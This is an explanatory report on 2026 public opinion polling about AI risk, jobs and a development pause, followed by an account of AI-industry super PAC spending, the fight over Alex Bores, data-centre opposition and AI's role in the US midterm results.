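Public First also put Politico's questions to people in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* gives the results. In each of these countries and the United States, more than half saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, while 30 to 40 per cent in each country preferred to continue.

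Only Britain had a majority in favour of a pause, and it was very narrow. The Romanian article claims that a majority want one, and its headline says that panic about AI is spreading globally, though all six countries polled are rich and Western.

In a separate study published in June, Public First surveyed a broader group of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. (The firm has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic funds.) Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Respondents in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about whether AI would improve society. Those in Nigeria were the most hopeful, followed by those in Vietnam, India and Brazil, where people often expect AI to bring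 growth and opportunity.

That third looks far higher than the 6 per cent of American voters who put AI in their top two issues, but much of the gap again comes from differences between the questions. It is easier to name AI as a concern for the next five years than to give it one of only two places on a list of today's issues.

In April, Opinium surveyed 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Forty-one per cent were afraid of AI and 48 per cent would rather avoid it, but 43 per cent expected to use it. Respondents worried more about others than about themselves. Fifty-seven per cent expected widespread unemployment, while 38 per cent of workers were worried about their own job. Sixty per cent thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, and 27 per cent thought it had harmed their own.

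### What people say to each other

Pollsters ask people for their opinions much more often than they ask whether people discuss them, so there is little evidence about their conversations. In the King's College London survey, most parents of 11- to 29-year-olds had not engaged with their children about AI, and only around three in ten had talked with them about what it might mean for the children's careers. Eom and colleagues found that 47 per cent of Americans had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. More people, 53 per cent, had themselves received a wrong answer from AI that sounded real.

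Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* argues that open questions get closer to conversation than multiple-choice ones, because they let people raise stories and contradictions that a list of choices would miss. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans why they considered AI unsafe, as part of polling that covered more than 10,000 people between April and August that year. The main reasons they gave were that it produces false information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that nobody controls or regulates it enough, and extinction was not among them. The survey took place a year before the Hugging Face attack, so the answers might be different now.

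People take some of their vocabulary for talking about AI from films. Theusch brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that people relate to it. Participants in Engagious's focus groups had mentioned the same film unprompted. These mentions don't show that films made anyone afraid. Theusch's main worry came from his work, because he could picture self-driving trucks doing his job, running up and down the motorway day and night.

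Personal experience of AI has spread quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in their private lives, 21 per cent of Americans used AI every day in November 2025, up from 14 per cent in April, while 38 per cent never used it, down from 51 per cent. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72 per cent had used at least one major AI tool by August 2026, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. In February 2026, 58 per cent of the 1,741 voters surveyed for Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) said that AI had made their lives noticeably different.

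Civiqs and the Annenberg Public Policy Center both found that the heaviest users of AI think best of it. This may be because enthusiasts are the first to adopt a new tool, rather than because using AI eases people's worries. If familiarity brought comfort, concern should have fallen as millions more people became users, but it didn't. Even among the daily users in the Rutgers survey, nearly half were worried. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments and is deeply concerned about what it does to children.

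The picture at work is similarly mixed. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and 21 per cent of workers said they used AI in their jobs, up from 16 per cent in 2024. The Next Web (2026) reports that far more workers were worried than hopeful about where this would lead. Among the public, 23 per cent expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 73 per cent of AI experts.

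### How people make sense of AI

*Method, Mind, and Morality* looks at the ideas people bring to such conversations. Anthis and colleagues collected millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI from 2018 to 2024. They used a program to sort the texts into topics by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings. They read the most typical texts on each topic and discussed the topics with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and another 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

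They identified four difficulties that people face when they try to understand AI. News arrives faster than anyone can follow. Colleagues, friends and relatives use the same words for different things. It is hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong, and every choice sacrifices one goal for another. To cope, people rely on ready-made assumptions, which they argue about in three debates. The first is about whether AI comes from rules that engineers write or from abilities that emerge when companies train ever larger systems. The second is about whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind. The third is about what people should do with AI, above all whether to speed up or slow down its development.

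The study maps the ideas in circulation but can't show how common each one is among the public, because all the interviewees were professionals and people who post on Twitter aren't typical either. Polls can partly show this. When Eom and colleagues asked Americans whether generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, 42 per cent agreed, 33 per cent disagreed and the rest took no side. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

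When they hear about the Hugging Face attack, people who think of AI as a tool will ask which employee was careless, while people who think of it as a mind will ask what the agents wanted. The two groups can argue without noticing that they disagree about what kind of thing an agent is. Many people haven't settled that question themselves. Sixty-five per cent of Eom and colleagues' respondents agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, so at least some of those who thought such systems only follow orders also wanted to hold them responsible.

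*Why They Disagree*, the study of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, shows why these arguments are hard for outsiders to follow. Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions and the chain of premises behind each, typically four to seven premises long. In 76 per cent of cases the speaker left at least one premise unspoken. For instance, when Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, he relied on the unstated premise that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Speakers were most likely to leave out their values and definitions, perhaps because these seemed too obvious to mention.

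Koçak and colleagues also checked whether optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic contradicted each other. They did in 82 per cent of pairs on existential risk, 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships. In most pairs about jobs, both conclusions could therefore be true. For example, AI could create new occupations and also ruin people who are too old to retrain.

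Even a real contradiction may be about values rather than facts. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will recover without government help, and evidence could eventually settle both questions. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average justifies the disruption, which is a question of values.

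Values matter even more in the dispute about chatbots as companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, points to measured reductions in users' loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements, but he doubts that feeling less lonely with an artificial partner is the benefit people were hoping for. A larger study of loneliness would not bring the two closer to agreement, though it might help a listener see what they disagree about.

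## AI in the US midterm campaigns of 2026

On 3 November 2026, halfway through President Trump's term, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. AI had become a campaign issue for two largely separate reasons. From August 2025, technology investors, executives and eventually Anthropic gave tens of millions of dollars to groups that wanted Congress to regulate AI, some lightly and others strictly. The groups' advertisements rarely mentioned AI. Over the same months, people who lived near planned data centres, which house the computers that run AI, organised against them. Their complaints were mostly about electricity, water and land, and candidates of both parties took them up.

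### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. The group says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In practice it wants one light set of national rules that would override state laws such as California's SB 53.

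Leading the Future copied the strategy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The strategy is to raise so much money that politicians fear becoming the next target, and to help friends in both parties. Newsmax reports that a Fairshake affiliate spent more than $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesman, according to the newsletter HR NEWS.

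Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noticed a weakness in the plan within three months. Only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, so few voters cared what Congress did about it. Far more people had an opinion about AI, and many of them were angry about it.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First. It wants leading AI companies to disclose more about their systems and states to remain free to pass their own laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the company had given $40 million by November.

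| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Non-profit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Money raised by autumn 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
| Largest known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |

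The totals come from Koltai's reading of election filings and from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Earlier announcements were less reliable. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million. The larger figure probably included promised donations, which were as useful for frightening politicians as money already received.

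The money in both networks is hard for outsiders to trace. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and as of April it had disclosed only Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future's donors are public, but it paid more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that a watchdog believes this broke disclosure rules.

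According to Sledge's (2026) analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action couldn't spend Anthropic's money on elections. This condition means less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the non-profit's other work, money from other donors becomes available for campaigns. Public First Action passed about $24 million to its three super PACs.

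Newspapers often called the campaign spending a war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic gave company money, while on the other side OpenAI's president and investors gave their own money to Leading the Future. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, but *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive it.

### Advertisements that left out AI

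Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by the two networks. Leading the Future funded both an advertisement telling Democrats in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and one telling Republicans in Texas that Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. Many of the advertisements on both sides didn't mention AI.

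The Los Angeles Times found the same pattern on television. One spot praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies, and another quoted Trump's praise for a Utah Republican. Federal law requires an advertisement to say who paid for it, but viewers learn very little from a name like "Jobs and Democracy PAC". The Texas Tribune (2026) made this complaint about the groups active in the Texas primary elections.

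The advertisements presumably didn't mention AI because the subject would not win votes in early 2026. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, gives another reason in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), which is that part of the audience for such spending is other politicians. A legislator who sees a colleague suffer for writing an AI law, or prosper after opposing one, will understand the point even if the advertisement doesn't mention AI.

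An advertisement of this kind could be entirely true, but viewers couldn't learn from it why the sponsor wanted a candidate in Congress. The candidate's victory therefore wasn't evidence of whether viewers agreed with the sponsor on AI.

Most of the candidates the networks backed won their primaries. By the summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won and one had lost, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office reprinted. The group had spent $1.4 million on the candidate who lost, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. Public First had lost only one of 11 races. But many of these candidates were already in Congress and would probably have won anyway.

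Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, and the money may have made the difference. She led by little more than 1,000 votes after the count, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). In Montana, a Republican who lost by 30 points blamed his defeat on $877,000 in advertisements from the other network. His explanation is harder to believe because the margin was so wide.

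### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for companies that develop the most advanced AI. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where the incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner can expect to win the seat. In November Leading the Future named Bores as its first target.

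Bores was far from the frontrunner at the time, and Weigel thought the attack helped him. Bores could now tell Democrats that rich men in the AI industry were afraid of him, and he did so at every opportunity.

The first advertisements appeared in December. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, contrasts the one attacking Bores over AI regulation with one supporting Gober in Texas. The Gober advertisement called him a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was a phrase about investment in American technology.

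Later advertisements turned to a subject that angered Manhattan Democrats more. They linked Bores to deportations because he had once worked for Palantir, a data company that supplies software to ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores said that he had left because of the company's work for ICE. The advertisements gave viewers no hint of who was paying for them. Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's donors included Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir. The advertisements were therefore misleading about their motive, even where their facts were right.

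Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* incorrectly reported that Leading the Future was supporting Bores.

Published spending totals for the race differ because they count different groups. Sledge gives $21.3 million for the two main networks, which HR NEWS divides into roughly $8.2 million against Bores and $13.2 million for him. Rogelberg also includes other groups that favoured regulation, and gives a total of $19 million for Bores. On either count, Bores's supporters spent at least 50% more than his opponents.

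He lost on 23 June. With most of the votes counted, he had 35 per cent and Micah Lasher, another assembly member, had 39 per cent. Lasher had the support of Nadler and the state's governor, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

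Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its target, Bores, but the winner had promised much the same regulation. Public First spent more and still failed to get its candidate elected. Bores told The Intercept that his opponents' money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though as the defeated candidate he had an interest in believing this. He did climb from the middle of a crowded field to within about four points of the winner. Either sympathy for a candidate under attack or the $13 million spent on advertising in his favor could explain his rise.

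### Power bills, water and land

Georgia's elections in November 2025 showed how AI could become a local issue. Voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices. Peter Hubbard, one of the winning Democrats, accused the commission of "rubber-stamping" increases. Georgia Power had raised its prices six times in two years, and a typical household was paying $175 a month. The company wanted to spend another $15 billion on generating capacity, mainly for data centres, and Hubbard asked whether ordinary customers would pay for it.

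Data centres were only part of the reason for higher electricity bills. Utilities were also modernising the grid and strengthening it against storms and wildfires, as AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) explains. Some later accounts exaggerated the data centres' effect. Birnbaum and Allison, in *Data centres to deepfakes*, write that electricity bills had surged by up to 267 per cent. That figure appears to come from an earlier Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices near data centres, which make up only part of a household's bill.

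By the summer of 2026, local opponents had blocked or delayed dozens of data centre projects, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Candidates from both parties took up the issue. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes a Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin who mocked a Democrat as "data center David Crowley". In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won a Republican primary for the House after promising to stop data centres. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called for state and federal moratoriums days before he won his party's Senate primary.

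It is less clear how far the protesters share the fear that people will lose control of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026. Sixty-five per cent opposed a data centre in their own community, and the researchers asked them why, in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent noise and other damage to their quality of life, and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water. Thirteen per cent expressed general distrust of AI or its makers, including one who wanted AI "proven safe" before companies used it on a massive scale.

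That 13 per cent probably understates worry about AI among the opponents. People asked an open question give the reason that comes to mind first, and someone frightened of superintelligence may still complain to the county about water, because that is something the county can act on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports exit polls in which voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also opposed data centres near them, while those who expected it to help were more open to them.

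In a commentary listed on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page, David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns against the technology's dangers, argued after the election that the vote wasn't really about data centres and that people want a pause on AI itself. Nearly half of Americans told Politico's pollsters in September that they favoured a pause. But people can want both a pause and cheaper electricity, and the survey gives no reason to think that most opponents of a data centre would stop objecting to it if AI were proved safe.

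### Why the spending fell after the primaries

Sledge compared election filings with independent ratings of how close each race was. The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, over two-fifths of it on Bores, and then nearly stopped spending. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. Only 31 per cent of Leading the Future's general-election spending, about $2.3 million, went to competitive races. Competitive general-election races received 5 per cent of everything the two networks had spent directly on candidates.

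They hadn't run out of money. Leading the Future's network still held $34 million in October.

Sledge's explanation is that AI had become too unpopular. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence in politics, told him that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Some donors acted as if this were true. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, and Ron Conway, the only Democrat among Leading the Future's named funders, said in October that he wouldn't give again. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

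Leading the Future says it concentrated on primaries because money has more effect there. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, the group reasons that money can make an unknown candidate familiar and influence the candidate's views on AI. This is plausible, because few people vote in primaries, and in a safe seat those voters effectively choose the winner. In the general election, with more than $11 billion going into political advertising of all kinds, a few million dollars from an AI group would have made little difference.

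In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described both sides as ready to campaign hard until November. Carson had said that Public First would spend in 50 to 60 races, but it ended up backing 17 candidates for Congress.

Some of the money also moved to efforts that Sledge's count of direct spending on candidates may not cover. At the end of August, Build American AI said it had $50 million and would defend data centres with advertising and local organising, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) adds that the group was setting up another super PAC, Building the Future, to support state as well as federal candidates. Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) treats this as an expansion rather than a retreat.

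These explanations are compatible. An industry that knows it is unpopular has good reason to avoid close races, buy goodwill from candidates who are certain to win and argue its case through a non-profit. Unpopularity explains Public First's behaviour less well, because most voters agreed with its position on regulation, though the candidates it backed would still have had to defend taking money that came partly from an AI company.

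### Polls on AI money

In an April Politico poll of 2,035 adults, only 9 per cent had heard of Leading the Future, while 48 per cent had heard of the National Rifle Association, the gun lobby.

Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling organisation, and Guardrails Action surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About 85 per cent were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending to influence the midterms, and about 72 per cent were concerned about AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, doing the same. Common Dreams reported that roughly three-quarters, including three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives.

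Guardrails Action campaigns for strict AI rules, and its head, Shaunna Thomas, also founded a super PAC that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry. She used the poll results to warn politicians against taking AI money, so she had an interest in a high figure. The question was also likely to produce one, because it is easy to tell a pollster that money from an unpopular source would put you off, and many of the people who said so would never have voted for the candidate anyway.

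Together, the two polls suggest that backing from AI money hurts candidates most when somebody tells voters about it, because people who have never heard of Leading the Future can't hold its support against anyone. Senator Chris Murphy drew this conclusion in the spring, when he advised fellow Democrats to make the industry's spending an issue.

### The results of 3 November

Democrats took control of Congress, and several of the winners had campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio two years after the cryptocurrency industry helped to unseat him. Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) also lists House candidates in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who used the same theme.

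The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general-election race, but its candidate lost. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. The network also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, both Republicans who lost.

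Both sides could still claim success. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled, and that ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed so many candidates in safe seats. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI Act.

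Local ballot measures gave the clearest verdict on data centres, because people voted on the subject itself rather than on a candidate or party. Voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 cases, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

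These places don't represent the country. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, including four in Wilmington, and a town usually holds such a vote because a developer has arrived and residents object. Some reports also misstated the result. Talking Points Memo's article says that voters *approved* limits in 40 of 41 instances and includes North Dakota among the places that did so. It also mentions "the outright ban" in Ohio, as if the whole state had adopted one, when only three communities had.

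### How much AI weighed in the vote

Fifty-six per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, according to the exit polling in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

The 56 per cent is much higher than earlier measures of AI's importance to voters. In June, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Rogelberg reported that month that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, had found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found in the autumn that 44 per cent of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, which placed it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came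 first, at 84 per cent.

AI probably mattered more to voters by November, after a summer of protests and break-ins and Jacob Coxon's warning in September. But a voter can call any number of issues a major factor. CBS News, which published the exit poll's findings on data centres, says data centres weren't the most important issue.

It is also hard to tell how many votes the issue of AI changed. In the August survey, 48 per cent of those who opposed local data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for a Republican. Opposition was still linked to voting intention after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Yet people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he championed them. Republicans also lost in places where AI hardly came up, so a candidate like Andrews might have won even if she had given her opponent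 a different nickname.

### What the winners want, and whether the parties are dividing

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and the winners' first proposals were mostly short statements. Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and demand transparency and technical standards for generative AI. Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressive Democrats, wanted the new majority to make it a top priority to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology executives many subpoenas. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

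Leading the Future cannot rely on all the candidates it supported. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation after the group spent more than $2 million on him. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, was closer to the group's position and stressed innovation and competitiveness.

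Voters in both parties lean against data centres, Democrats more strongly. Pew found that 75 per cent of Democratic voters dislike leaders who support building them nearby, and 5 per cent like it. Among Republican voters, 44 per cent dislike it, 14 per cent like it and the rest are indifferent. AI was very important to 54 per cent of Democratic voters and 34 per cent of Republican ones. Republican politicians who defend data centres therefore annoy many of their own supporters, but Republican voters are less likely than Democratic ones to vote on the issue.

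Politicians were more divided over data centres than their voters were. Before the election, Trump told Americans that those who wanted to live in "squalor" shouldn't have a data centre, while many Democrats campaigned against them. By November, some Republicans had distanced themselves from Trump on the issue. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" where her party most needed it to.

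A law on AI would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and Trump could veto it. Democrats would therefore need Republican partners, but Public First lost several of the Republicans it had hoped to send to Congress. Celeste Maloy of Utah is one who remains, and her bill would have the government evaluate AI systems for nuclear-related risks. The super PAC advertisement that helped her in the primary quoted Trump's praise of her and did not mention AI.
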